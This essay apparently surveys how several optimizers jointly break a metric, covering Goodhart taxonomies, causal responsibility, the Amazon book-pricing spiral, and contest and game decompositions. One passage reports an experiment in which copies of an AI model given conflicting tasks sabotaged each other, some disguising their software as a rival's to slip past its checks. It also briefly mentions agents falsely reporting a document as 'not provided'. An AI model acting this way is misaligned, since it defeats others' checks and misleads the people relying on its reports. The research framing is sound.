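# When independent optimizers become adversaries: diagnosing proxy failures that several parties cause together

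## Metrics, goals and the published definitions of an adversary

A metric is a measurable quantity that someone tries to increase in place of a goal that is harder to measure, such as test scores in place of learning, or clicks in place of satisfied customers. An optimizer is the person, firm, program or selection process that pushes the metric up. People usually choose a metric because it tracks the goal under ordinary conditions. A proxy failure occurs when an optimizer pushes so hard that the metric stops tracking the goal and keeps rising while the goal stalls or suffers. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, trace the problem's usual name, Goodhart's law, to the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about British monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

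Several optimizers can together cause a proxy failure that none of them would have caused alone. Each may have been improving its own metric in good faith, or they may have been competing, or one may have been exploiting how another would respond. The damage can look the same in all these cases, but the repairs differ. A shared limit helps when parties overload a common system by accident, but it does little against a party that feeds a rival false data. Published definitions disagree about what separates an adversary from an optimizer that contributes to a failure in good faith.

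### One scout, one metric

Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), the blog post that was the starting point for the later classifications, uses one example to illustrate every type of failure. Height correlates with basketball ability, so a scout who wants good players might select by height. Ability is the goal, height is the metric and the scout is the optimizer.

A metric can fail in three ways without any other party acting. In a regressional failure, selecting for the metric also selects for the difference between the metric and the goal. If the metric is height and the goal is basketball skill, height helps, but Garrabrant puts the best player at 6′3″, and a random seven-footer would probably be worse. In an extremal failure, very high values of the metric occur in circumstances where its usual relation to the goal no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″,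 had a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. In a causal failure, someone raises the metric in a way that does not affect the goal. For example, a person who wants to be taller might notice that tall people play basketball well and take up the sport, which would improve their skill (now the metric) but not their height (now the goal).

Manheim and Garrabrant put this more formally. A system can be in many states *s*. The "regulator", their word for the party whose goal is at stake, cares about G(*s*) but can act only on a metric M(*s*), so it sets a cutoff *c* and admits only the states where M(*s*) is at least *c*. In the regressional case, which involves only the regulator, M is G plus random noise. As the regulator raises *c*, the remaining states have high G but also unusually favourable noise, so G falls predictably short of M. This happens with any inexact metric.

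Garrabrant's remaining type needs a second party. Aspiring professionals who know that scouts select by height might just lie about theirs.

### Where the line has moved

In this type, which Garrabrant calls adversarial, anyone who optimizes a proxy gives adversaries a reason "to correlate their goal with your proxy". The model assumes another agent whose goal differs from yours and who knows which proxy you are optimizing. Both goals depend on common resources, so they are naturally opposed. The agent therefore has reason to make high values of your proxy coincide with what it wants, which stops them from coinciding with what you want. The lying applicant meets all these conditions, so Garrabrant did not need to separate them, but later authors kept different parts of the model.

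In their opening summary, Manheim and Garrabrant call a failure adversarial when "an agent with different goals than the regulator causes the collapse". This requires neither opposition to the regulator nor knowledge of the metric. Their detailed definition of adversarial misalignment does require knowledge, since the agent applies its own selection pressure "knowing the regulator will apply different selection pressure". An agent that wrecks a metric without realising that anyone relies on it therefore fits the summary but not the detailed definition.

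They also include cobra effects, named after a possibly untrue story in which British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect the bounty. In their notation, the agent's new goal is its old goal plus the regulator's metric. The breeders' goals didn't conflict with the authorities' over snakes until the bounty gave them a reason to breed cobras, so a regulator can partly cause the difference in goals.

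In a 2018 draft, *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, Manheim wrote that the joint paper had relied far too much on the pairing of one agent with one regulator. He proposed five kinds of multi-party failure instead, but said he was unsure whether the list was complete or whether the kinds overlapped. The finished version, *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018), says a multi-agent failure occurs when a party that could do well in some circumstances acts against its own interest because of what other parties do. This definition applies whether or not anyone acts with malice.

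Two of Manheim's five modes involve no malicious party. In accidental steering, several parties alter a system in ways that at least one of them did not anticipate, and trigger one of the single-party failures. In his toy models, each party stays below a threshold that their combined effect crosses. In coordination failure, parties clash even though their goals are potentially compatible. His example is science funding, where researchers who would all benefit from one another's results waste effort competing for a fixed pool of grants.

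The other three have an "opponent" and a "victim". In adversarial optimization, the opponent uses a model of the victim to find the cases that the victim handles badly. For example, a chess engine might learn which openings a particular rival plays worst. In input spoofing and filtering, the opponent plants false evidence or hides true evidence. Fake product reviews are an everyday example. In goal co-option, the opponent controls the system that the victim runs or relies on, and can change what the victim does.

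The definitions of the failure modes changed between the draft and the paper. In the draft, even accidental steering involved a victim. The draft also classed exploiting quirks in another party's goal function as goal co-option, while the paper classed it as adversarial optimization. The distinctions among the three opponent modes seem to matter less than the distinction between all three and honest accident.

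*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, classifies failures by whether the parties' objectives are identical, mixed or opposed, and by whether anyone wants the parties to cooperate. When parties with the same objective fail to cooperate, the failure is miscoordination. When their objectives overlap only in part, it is conflict. When cooperation is unwelcome, as between competing sellers, the failure is collusion. The report marks the remaining case, fully opposed objectives with cooperation wanted, "N/A" because every gain for one party is an equal loss for another, so cooperation offers no joint benefit.

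They use "identical" in a strict sense that covers teammates who win or lose together but not two contestants who want the same prize, whose objectives are only symmetrical. Parties with identical objectives can still fail to coordinate. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned one GPT-3.5 model on the American convention of yielding to the right for emergency vehicles and another on an Indian convention of yielding to the left. Either convention works well among drivers who share it, but the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.

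"Conflict", by contrast, is broad. It covers any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that the parties could have made better for at least one of them without making it worse for another, so wars, lawsuits and exhausted fisheries all count. Hammond and colleagues list vulnerabilities among the "risk factors" that can lie behind a failure, rather than making exploitation of a weakness its own category. They note that Manheim's focus on over-optimization covers only some of those factors.

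Two newer works on AI agents also sort by the parties' interests. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, separates miscoordination from "strategic and incentive failures" between agents whose principals (the people or organisations they act for) have divergent interests. The second class includes cases where agents innocently drain a shared resource and cases of "policy exploitation", in which one agent finds a flaw in its counterparty and builds a strategy around it. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) records more than 2,500 runs between agents serving different principals and arranges its 488 scenarios from cooperative through mixed-motive to competitive.

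### Three tests, and a case that splits them

The published definitions use different tests for an adversary. Manheim and Garrabrant's summary requires only a goals test, under which an adversary is any party that has a different goal.

Under a payoffs test, an adversary is a party whose gain is the other's loss. Hammond and colleagues sort by payoffs, and Fronsdal makes the idea precise in *A Model of Goodhart's Law*. Fronsdal counts two parties' goals as at odds if the direction of change that raises one goal fastest is more than 90 degrees from the direction that raises the other fastest. A small step in one party's direction then sets the other party back.

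Under a modelling test, a party is an adversary if it acts on some representation of how the other will behave. Manheim's opponent meets this test, and so does the agent who acts "knowing" how the regulator will select. Manheim's electricity market example shows that a party needs little more than this to be an adversary. An owner of power plants who knows how the grid's software sets prices can time maintenance to move prices in the owner's favor, as Enron legally did.

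Suppose two sellers share an online marketplace. One sells garden tools for profit and the other sells second-hand books to fund a charity. Each e-mails the marketplace's customers, counts clicks and ignores the other seller. Customers tolerate ten messages a week in total and mute the marketplace if they get more. Each seller sends six a week, and clicks and sales collapse for both.

| Classification | What decides | The two sellers |
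|---|---|---|
| *Goodhart Taxonomy* | Different goal, opposition and knowledge of the proxy, all together | Not adversarial |
| Manheim and Garrabrant, summary | Different goals | Adversarial |
| Manheim and Garrabrant, detailed definition | Knowledge of how the other party will select | Not adversarial |
| Manheim | The opponent's model of the victim | Accidental steering |
| Hammond and colleagues | Identical, mixed or opposed objectives | Conflict |

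The sellers have mixed interests, because each would like the other to send less, but both would be better off if each sent five messages. If they had sold the same goods and agreed on prices, Hammond and colleagues would have called the cooperation itself the failure.

Published accounts of overfishing differ in the same way. Manheim classifies it as accidental steering, because each fishing community sees only its own local stock. Hammond and colleagues list the depletion of a common natural resource under conflict. A commenter on Manheim's post *Multi-Agent Overoptimization and Embedded Agent World Models* pointed out that the problem would arise even if everyone knew exactly what overfishing would do. Better information would prevent overfishing by communities that were merely ignorant of the total catch, but not by communities that knew the total and each preferred to take the fish anyway.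 Manheim partly agrees, noting that real fishing groups are typically selfish, which makes the dynamics more extreme.

Manheim cites a real case similar to that of the two sellers, in which two automated pricing programs on Amazon drove the price of an unremarkable biology book to tens of millions of dollars. He counts it as accidental steering because each program followed a fixed linear formula and neither forecast the other's behavior. He also reports a suggestion from readers of the original account that someone who understood such formulas could quote misleading prices to obtain a discount. The programs would be the same, but the case would become input spoofing, only because a third party had modelled them.

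It is also hard to decide whose goals count in the goals test. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes agents inside a single organisation, each with its own task. An agent may benefit from furthering its own metric at the organisation's expense, and this problem is worse when the metrics are poor approximations of the organisation's goals. These agents count as rivals if their goals are the metrics they were built to increase, but not if their goal is the one shared by the people they act for.

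The modelling test is also not enough on its own. The best demonstration is an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). The researchers asked three copies of one AI model to migrate the same program, each to a different programming language, and did not tell the copies about one another. At the start, the agents' goals differed and their instructions were incompatible, but no agent had a model of any other. The agents soon concluded that someone was impeding them on purpose and turned to sabotage. Some disguised their own software as a rival's so that the rival's checks would overlook it, which is a clear use of a model of the victim.

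In many runs the agents then worked out that the others had conflicting orders and no ill will. They apologised, cleaned up and agreed a truce. With the model Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The agents' instructions stayed incompatible throughout, and the agents that made peace arguably understood their rivals better than those that resorted to sabotage. A test that checks only whether an agent models the other party would not distinguish between these two groups.

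The useful distinction is therefore between anticipation and exploitation. Anticipation is choosing an action based on how another party will respond, and the truce depended on it. Exploitation is anticipation in which one party gains by making the other's optimization work against the other's own goal.

### Is "adversarial" one category?

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* questions whether the original taxonomy should have an adversarial type at all. It objects that the category is too broad to be of much use, and that it is defined in terms of agents while the regressional and extremal types are defined statistically. This difference makes it very hard to show that the types are mutually exclusive or cover every case.

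The critic then conceded that a mixed set of definitions is probably the best anyone can do, and that "adversarial" is a good category but needs to be subdivided. One suggested subdivision is corrupted information, where deceiving the person in charge is easier than doing the job. The critic compared this with executives at Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, who inflated earnings statements because their bonuses depended on reported earnings.

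Fronsdal objects that the adversarial type does not belong on the list beside the other types, because an adversary can take advantage of any of them. He separates the mechanisms by which a proxy breaks from the process that sets them off. He calls the process naive when an agent is honestly trying to raise the proxy, and adversarial when the agent pursues a goal at odds with yours. He leaves open whether anyone can reliably tell the two apart.

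Research has tended to keep this separation, mostly by leaving adversaries out. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formalises the statistical side and considers only settings without a malicious or adversarial player. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues (2022) measured how a learned proxy diverges from a true score. They reserved "adversarial" for a system that "actively manipulates the proxy", judged the models of the time too weak to do this, and warned that their curves might not hold once models could.

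In a comment on *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, Manheim replied to the critic that all multi-agent failures are really single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or coordination failures. He added that some are tragedies of the commons and others involve one agent corrupting another, so not all are cases of an agent cheating its principal.

This is a large concession to Fronsdal, and it is probably right. Every joint failure then has two descriptions, one of how the metric failed and one of what the parties did to make it fail. The applicant who lies about height produces a causal failure, because only the recorded number goes up. The two sellers produce an extremal failure, because together they push the marketplace to the point where more e-mail no longer means more sales.

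The reply's list of causes is too short. Parties with perfectly aligned goals can steer a system into disaster without knowing the others exist, and it is a stretch to call that a failure to coordinate. Manheim's own paper is not fully consistent on this point, since it classifies overfishing as accidental steering and, in the same example, calls it a type of coordination failure.

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) reads the 2018 taxonomy as separating benign drift from optimization that seeks out the gap between proxy and goal. It concludes from the wider literature that the gap is a property of the proxy, not of the optimizer's intent. That seems a fair account of where the gap comes from, but it is less help in deciding what to do, since Garrabrant's remedies differ by type of failure. For the extremal type, he advises picking options that score high but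 not extremely high. For adversaries short of superintelligence, he suggests keeping the metric secret. Secrecy would not help the two sellers, because neither was watching the other's metric.

### The order of the questions

Someone diagnosing a failure can set the goals test aside early because it distinguishes almost no cases. Any two parties differ in some goal, and copies of one model differ as soon as someone gives them different instructions. It is more useful to ask first whether several parties caused the failure together. If one optimizer would have broken the metric alone, the other parties' motives are irrelevant.

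The next question is whether the parties' interests conflict, which contracts, accounts and scoring rules often show. The question of whether any party worked through another's response comes later because the evidence is harder to get. Shekkizhar and colleagues found agents reporting that a document was "not provided" when a colleague they had never contacted had it. An outside observer could not tell that mistake from deliberate deception without logs of each agent's actions. Behaviour that a system learned in training needs separate tests, since there may be no recorded plan. The choice of remedy comes last because it depends on all of these answers.

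## Showing that the failure is joint

A failure is joint if several optimizers produced it together and none would have produced it alone. This definition suggests two checks. In the solo check, investigators determine whether the failure would have occurred with each party acting by itself. In the removal check, they take one party out of the full group and determine whether the failure goes away. Lawyers call this second check the but-for test, because it establishes whether the harm would have happened but for what that party did. Real systems such as fisheries can't be rerun, so investigators usually do both checks by replaying logs, building a simulation or reasoning from a model.

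### Two models of harmless parties doing harm

Manheim gives two toy models of accidental steering, and both pass the solo check by construction. In the one he calls group overoptimization, several agents push on the same system. The metric M and the goal G rise together until the metric reaches a level *a*, and then the relation reverses:

- G = M, while M is at most *a*
- G = *a* − M, once M is above *a*

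Each agent alone can raise the metric by less than *a*, but together they can raise it by more than *a*. Suppose *a* is 10 and three agents can each add 4. One agent brings both the metric and the goal to 4, and two bring both to 8. All three bring the metric to 12, but the goal falls to −2. Each agent's belief about the metric was correct at every level it could reach alone, so testing the agents one at a time would never have exposed the problem.

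In the other model, the catastrophic threshold, each party *i* has its own variable *x*ᵢ, and that variable is its whole metric. The goal depends on the sum of everyone's variables, S, and on a threshold T:

- G = *a* + S, while S is at most T
- G = *a* − S, once S is above T

Because *a* is only a starting value, we can set it to zero. If T is 100 and each party adds 20, five parties bring the sum to exactly 100, and the goal is +100. A sixth party brings the sum to 120, and the goal drops to −120. Those last 20 units lower the goal by 220 for every party, including the one that added them.

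All six parties have the same formula for G, and if they could see the total, they would all choose to stop at five. The failure therefore doesn't require any conflict between them. Manheim describes these agents as collaborating, and says they have no obvious way to stay under the threshold because they cannot see one another's variables. They also get no warning from their metrics, because each one reads 20 both before and after the collapse.

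The six-party case passes both checks. Any party alone adds 20, which is safe, and removing any one of the six brings the total back to 100. The last party to join is no more to blame than the others, even though the harm began when it joined, because the order of arrival doesn't affect the sum.

### When removing one party changes nothing

If eight parties add 20 each, the sum is 160 and the goal is at −160. Removing any one of them improves the goal to −140, but the system is still well past the threshold. Each party can truthfully say that the collapse would have happened without it, so anyone who relies on the removal check will conclude that nobody was responsible.

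Philosophers call this overdetermination. *Degrees of Causation* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) illustrates it with three walkers who lift a fallen tree trunk off an injured jogger. Two people would have been enough, so the rescue did not depend on any one of the three, and under the but-for test none of them caused it.

The repair is to remove parties in groups. With eight parties, removing any two leaves 120, which is still too much, but removing any three leaves 100, which is safe. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) allows a cause to be a set of events, provided that changing all of them would undo the outcome and changing only some of them would not. By that definition every trio among the eight is a cause, and each party is part of one. Braham and van Hees build groups up instead. For them an action is a cause if it is a necessary member of some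 group of actual events that was enough to produce the result. Any six of the eight parties are enough, and each of those six is needed, so the actions of all eight count as causes.

In *Overdetermining Causes*, Schaffer disagrees with the view that only the group is a cause. He argues that when two rocks shatter a window at once, each throw is a cause in its own right. A diagnosis doesn't have to settle this dispute, because both views involve all eight parties.

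Some authors also measure how much each party contributed. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, count the smallest number of other changes, *k*, that would make the outcome depend on a given party, and set that party's degree of responsibility at 1/(*k* + 1). A voter in the majority in a 6–5 election has degree 1. In an 11–0 election, five other votes must switch before any single vote is decisive, so the degree is 1/6. With six parties at 20, each has degree 1. With eight, two others must leave before a third party's exit is decisive, so each has degree 1/3. These degrees are not shares, since those of six parties with degree 1 add up to 6. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) calls the measure "admittedly a naive definition" and offers 1/2ᵏ as an alternative, which would give each of the eight parties 1/4. The original measure matches ordinary judgement fairly well.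 In an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado, described in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), people played a counting game in groups and then rated each player's responsibility for the result. The Chockler–Halpern measure predicted the ratings better than a simple but-for model did.

Anyone who needs shares that add up to 1 can average over orders of removal. If the eight parties are removed one at a time in random order, the failure always ends with the third removal. Each party is equally likely to be third, so each gets 1/8. This average is the Shapley value, which, according to *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021), economists designed to divide a surplus fairly among the people who produced it.

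But an average can hide the facts that matter most for a diagnosis. In an example from Halpern, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. Halpern then varies the amount needed to kill them. The table adds the solo check and the Shapley shares for each case.

| Lethal amount | A alone | B alone | Shapley shares (A, B) | Joint failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
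| 120 kg | Fish live | Fish live | 1/2, 1/2 | Yes |
| 80 kg | Fish die | Fish live | 1, 0 | No, A was enough |
| 50 kg | Fish die | Fish die | 1/2, 1/2 | No, either was enough |

The shares are the same at 120 and at 50, so only the solo check shows that neither company could have killed the fish alone at 120, while either could have at 50.

Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, think the search for degrees of causation is a mistake. They argue that rival measures give very different results and that we have no basis for choosing between them. They would instead ask how much harm each party caused. If three people tip toxic liquid into a lake and most of one person's share evaporates, that person caused less pollution, and we need not add that they were less of a cause. This works well when the harm can be divided among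 the parties, but it is awkward when there is a threshold, because the amount each party caused then depends on who has already left. Of the eight parties, the first two to leave each improve the goal by 20, while the third improves it by 220, from −120 to +100.

For diagnosis, the size of the smallest group whose removal restores the goal is more useful than each party's share of responsibility, which matters later if someone has to pay.

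These calculations assume that the remaining parties don't change their behavior when one is removed, but real parties might. If one fishing fleet leaves, the others may take the fish it would have caught. A live trial would then show no improvement, even though the failure was joint.

### The $23 million book

The Amazon pricing spiral that Manheim cites is simple enough to check by hand. In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen describes how a postdoc in his lab went to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print developmental biology book, in spring 2011. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. The next day both new copies cost nearly $2.8 million.

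Eisen kept watching and worked out the rules. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so they doubled about every three days. Bordeebook's price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on April 18. The next day, profnath dropped its price to $106.23 and bordeebook followed to $134.97.

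Neither pricing rule makes prices climb indefinitely on its own. Against a rival who holds at $100, profnath's rule gives $99.83 and bordeebook's gives $127.06, and the price stays there. Only bordeebook's multiplier is above 1, but its markup compounded only because profnath's rule kept raising the price it was applied to. Profnath would have had to undercut by more than 21% to bring the product of the two multipliers below 1 and stop the climb. Manheim classifies the case under the threshold model, which fits loosely. The threshold applied to the product of the sellers' multipliers, not to a sum, and holding either price fixed would have ended the spiral.

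Both metrics looked perfect throughout, even as the chance of either seller making a sale fell to zero. Profnath had the cheapest new copy after each of its updates, and bordeebook kept its usual margin above profnath.

Although the sellers were rivals, neither was exploiting the other. Eisen guesses that profnath had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper, while bordeebook had none and planned to buy one if an order came in, relying on its better ratings to attract buyers at a higher price. Each program multiplied the other's last price without accounting for what the other would do next, and neither seller gained from the other's mistake.

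The bookseller Dan Gregory (2011) explains in *The Genetics of Book Price Design* that many sellers used programs to undercut everyone, and some used them to price above everyone. Most prices kept falling, often to a penny, as one would expect when two undercutting rules meet and the product is below 1. Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) report in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* that simple if-then rules like these are still far more widespread in online retail than learning systems. They had people build pricing rules on a dashboard modelled on commercial ones, where a seller can match, undercut or exceed a rival's price. They recorded each rule in full, so they could replay it against other opponents. Anyone with access to both sellers' rules can run the solo and removal checks in the same way.

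### What only looks joint

A failure can look joint even when one party is enough to cause it. Suppose one party in the threshold model adds 110 and three others add 20 each. All four push toward the threshold, but the large one crosses it alone, so removing the other three doesn't prevent the failure. However, a party's size alone is weak evidence that it could have caused the failure by itself. If one party adds 90 and another adds 20, neither crosses the threshold alone, and removing either one prevents the failure.

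An outside shock can also cause the failure while several parties happen to be active. For example, disease may kill the fish while the boats are out. The test is to remove all the parties. If the failure remains, they did not cause it. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) subtracts the probability that the failure would have happened anyway before dividing responsibility. In its example, two self-driving cars meet at an icy junction and crash because neither brakes. Even if both had braked, the ice would have caused a crash with probability 0.12, so only the remaining 0.88 is divided between them. The car with the better chance of stopping gets 0.64 and the other gets 0.24.

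A shock can also combine with what the parties do. If a drought lowers the threshold from 100 to 60 while four parties add 20 each, their total of 80 causes a failure only because of the drought. The failure is still joint, but the parties had stayed within the old limit, which matters when judging whether they were careless.

Finally, the metric may have been bad before anyone optimized it. Manheim sets such cases aside, including biased training data, as more basic design failures. In both his models, raising the metric serves the goal until the parties go too far. If there is no such period in the records, adding or removing parties will not explain the failure. The records need to come from outside the suspected system. Manheim cites a program that predicts more crime in certain neighbourhoods, which brings more police, who then record more crime. Its predictions would seem to match the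 crime figures even if they had been wrong from the start.

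## Judging whether the parties' interests conflict

After establishing that several parties broke a metric together, an investigator can ask whether they wanted incompatible things. The investigator needs to answer this separately for the parties' metrics and their goals, because the two often differ.

Suppose two laboratories work on the same disease, and a foundation divides a fixed sum between them each year. If each laboratory judges itself by its share, the metrics are zero-sum, because one share can rise only if the other falls. But both laboratories want a cure, and each would benefit from the other's discoveries, so their goals are positive-sum, meaning that some joint choices leave both better off than others do. Conversely, two rival election campaigns may each count the voters they contact. Both counts can rise together, but only one candidate can win the seat.

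To test the metrics, an investigator can add up the parties' scores under different choices. If the total never changes, the metrics are constant-sum, which for this purpose is the same as zero-sum. To test the goals, the investigator can look for another available outcome that every party would have preferred. However hard the parties fought, they were not pure opponents if such an outcome existed.

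### Capturing a resource and using it

Manheim builds his models of coordination failure on this gap between metrics and goals. Several agents with limited budgets bid for shares of a fixed resource. Each agent spends part of its budget on bidding and the rest on using what it captures. Its share equals its bid divided by the sum of all bids. The agents' goals depend on how well they collectively use the resource. Capturing the resource is zero-sum, since the shares always add up to one, but using it can be positive-sum.

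For example, suppose two research groups share a telescope and each has a budget of 60. If each bids 10, each gets half the nights and has 50 left to analyse the data. If each bids 30, each still gets half the nights but has only 30 left. Each group's metric is its share of the nights, so it doesn't reflect this loss. If only one group went back to bidding 10, its share would drop to a quarter.

Manheim describes two versions of resource contention. In "unintended resource contention", the parties may differ in their preferences or abilities. Parties with different preferences fight over who controls the allocation. A less capable party can harm its own goal by outbidding a more capable one and then using the resource badly. In "unnecessary resource contention", all parties have the same reward function but still overspend if they don't coordinate.

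In the second version, the parties try to outbid each other even though they want exactly the same thing. A party that knew this would have little reason to outbid its rival, but Manheim assumes that the agents start with no knowledge of one another and that each optimizes its own metric. The waste therefore comes from the metric and from ignorance, not from conflicting goals.

### What a contest costs

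Economists have a standard model for estimating this kind of waste, the lottery contest that Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980. Each rival spends money to win a share of a prize and can't get the money back. With a prize of 100, a rival's payoff is:

payoff = 100 × (own spending ÷ total spending) − own spending

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party can gain by changing only its own. *Best-Response Dynamics in Lottery Contests* (Ghosh and Goldberg, 2023) gives the equilibrium for *n* equal rivals. For this prize of 100, each rival spends 100(*n* − 1)/*n*². Two rivals each spend 25, receive 50 and keep 25, so together they spend half the prize. Ten rivals each spend 9, receive 10 and keep 1, so together they spend 90. If the ten had agreed to spend 1 each, they would have received the same shares and kept 9 each.

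Such agreements are hard to keep. A rival whose opponents spend Y in total does best by spending √(100Y) − Y. Suppose two rivals start by spending 1 each, which leaves each with 49. The first rival's best reply is to spend 9, which wins 90% of the prize and leaves it with 81. The second rival's best reply to 9 is 21. The first then raises its spending to about 24.8, and the second to almost exactly 25. Each rival has only responded to what the other was spending at the time, without forecasting anything.

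Ghosh and Goldberg prove that two equal rivals who take turns like this approach the equilibrium very quickly. Larger groups of equal rivals also reach it, with high probability, if one randomly chosen rival moves at a time. Rivals with different costs may never settle, even if there are only two.

Manheim's own example of contention is grant-seeking, and surveys have measured how much time it takes. According to a survey cited in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019), faculty at top American universities spend 8% of their total time, and 19% of their research time, preparing grant proposals. For *Can’t We Do Better?*, Schweiger (2023) surveyed applicants for Austrian energy research grants. A new proposal took about 50 working days, and at the prevailing success rate, applicants spent about 300 person-days for every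 proposal that won funding.

Gross and Bergstrom model how much science loses this way. A funder values proposals only as a way to find the best projects, but researchers give up research time to write them. In the simplest version, where reviewers rank proposals perfectly, the author of the weakest project that still wins funding gives up research worth as much as the grant is worth to that author. Suppose the project is worth 60 units of science and the grant also brings a promotion worth 20. The author will sacrifice up to 80 units of other research. At 80, the author breaks even, but science gains only the project's 60 units, for a net loss of 20.

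Better projects leave a surplus, because a strong idea is easier to write up well. Whether the programme helps science depends on the size of that surplus. Gross and Bergstrom find that a programme can do more harm than good when grants are few and bring large private rewards. The surveys are firm evidence of the time spent, but the model shows only that a net loss is possible, because Gross and Bergstrom chose its numbers for illustration and did not fit them to data.

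### Splitting a payoff table

A contest mixes shared and opposed interests, which are easy to separate when there are two parties. For each combination of choices, the shared part is half the sum of the two payoffs, which both parties receive. The opposed part is half the difference, which the first party gains and the second loses. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) shows that every two-party payoff table has exactly one such split.

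The prisoner's dilemma is a useful test. Two parties each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

| First party, second party | Payoffs | Shared part | Opposed part (first party's side) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0, 5 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
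| Defect, cooperate | 5, 0 | 2.5 | +2.5 |
| Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |

The shared part is largest when both parties cooperate. A party that defects lowers the shared part by 0.5 or 1.5, depending on what the other does, but gains 2.5 in the opposed part, so both parties defect.

In this sense, the prisoner's dilemma contains a lot of conflict. But in the opposed part, defecting adds 2.5 to a party's own side whatever the other party does, so neither needs to react to the other. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2018), in *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games*, find that two-party games that give the same incentives as a zero-sum game and also the same incentives as a game of pure common interest almost always have a dominant choice, one that is best regardless of what the other party does. The opposed part of the prisoner's dilemma is a game of this kind. Its size measures how much the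 parties can take from each other, but not whether they will keep changing their choices in response to each other or settle on fixed ones.

### Incentives and side effects

Candogan and colleagues answer that question with a different split, which divides payoffs into three parts and works for any number of parties.

The nonstrategic part is what a party receives purely because of what the others do. The party may care about it a great deal but can't change it, so it gives the party no reason to choose one option over another. It equals the average of the party's payoffs over its own options, with the other parties' choices held fixed. In the prisoner's dilemma, it is 4 if the counterpart cooperates (the average of 3 and 5) and 0.5 if the counterpart defects (the average of 0 and 1).

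Subtracting these averages leaves the parties' incentives, which have two parts. In the potential part, a single quantity, called the potential, changes by exactly the amount that any party gains or loses when it changes its choice. In the harmonic part, incentives are cyclical. *No-regret learning in harmonic games* (Legacci, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a situation where, if one party has a reason to move toward a combination of choices, others have a reason to move away from it.

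| First party, second party | Payoffs | Nonstrategic | Potential | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0, 5 | 0.5, 4 | −0.5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5, 0 | 4, 0.5 | 1, −0.5 | 0, 0 |
| Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

The harmonic part is half the difference between the two parties' remaining payoffs, minus a correction for the effect of each party's own choice alone. In the third row, half the difference is (1 − (−0.5))/2, or 0.75. The first party averages 0.75 when it defects and the second averages −0.75 when it cooperates, so the correction, which is half the gap between those averages, is also 0.75. The harmonic part is therefore zero in this row, as it is in the others.

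With two parties and two options each, you can check for a harmonic part more quickly by going round the four combinations of choices, changing one party's choice at a time, and adding up what each mover gains. In the prisoner's dilemma, starting from both cooperating, the first party gains 2 by defecting, and the second then gains 1 by defecting. The first loses 1 by going back to cooperating, and the second then loses 2 by doing the same. The total is zero, so the prisoner's dilemma has no harmonic part and is a potential game. Its potential is 0 when both cooperate, 2 when one defects and 3 when both do.

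The nonstrategic column explains this result, which seems strange for the most famous example of a conflict between individual and common interest. Without that column, mutual defection would give each party 0.5 and mutual cooperation −1, so both would be better off defecting. Defecting raises a party's own payoff by 1 or 2 but lowers the other's by 3 or 4. This harm is a side effect that neither party takes into account, because it falls entirely on the other party.

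Candogan and colleagues prove more generally that the nonstrategic part of any game can be changed, leaving the rest alone, so that the pure equilibria (those without random choices) are exactly the outcomes that nobody could improve on without hurting someone else. Two groups of parties can therefore have the same incentives and behave the same way, yet one may do serious damage while the other does none. Knowing what each party prefers to do isn't enough to tell the groups apart, so an investigator also has to measure how each party's choices affect the others.

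The waste in a contest is the same sort of side effect. Hwang and Rey-Bellet show that a contest gives its players the same incentives as a zero-sum game. For the two rivals with a prize of 100, each payoff equals a zero-sum payoff plus 50 minus whatever the other rival spends. At equilibrium each spends 25 and the zero-sum payoff is 0 for both, so each gets 50 − 25 = 25. Both would gain if both spent less, but neither can lower the other's spending by lowering its own.

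### Settling or cycling

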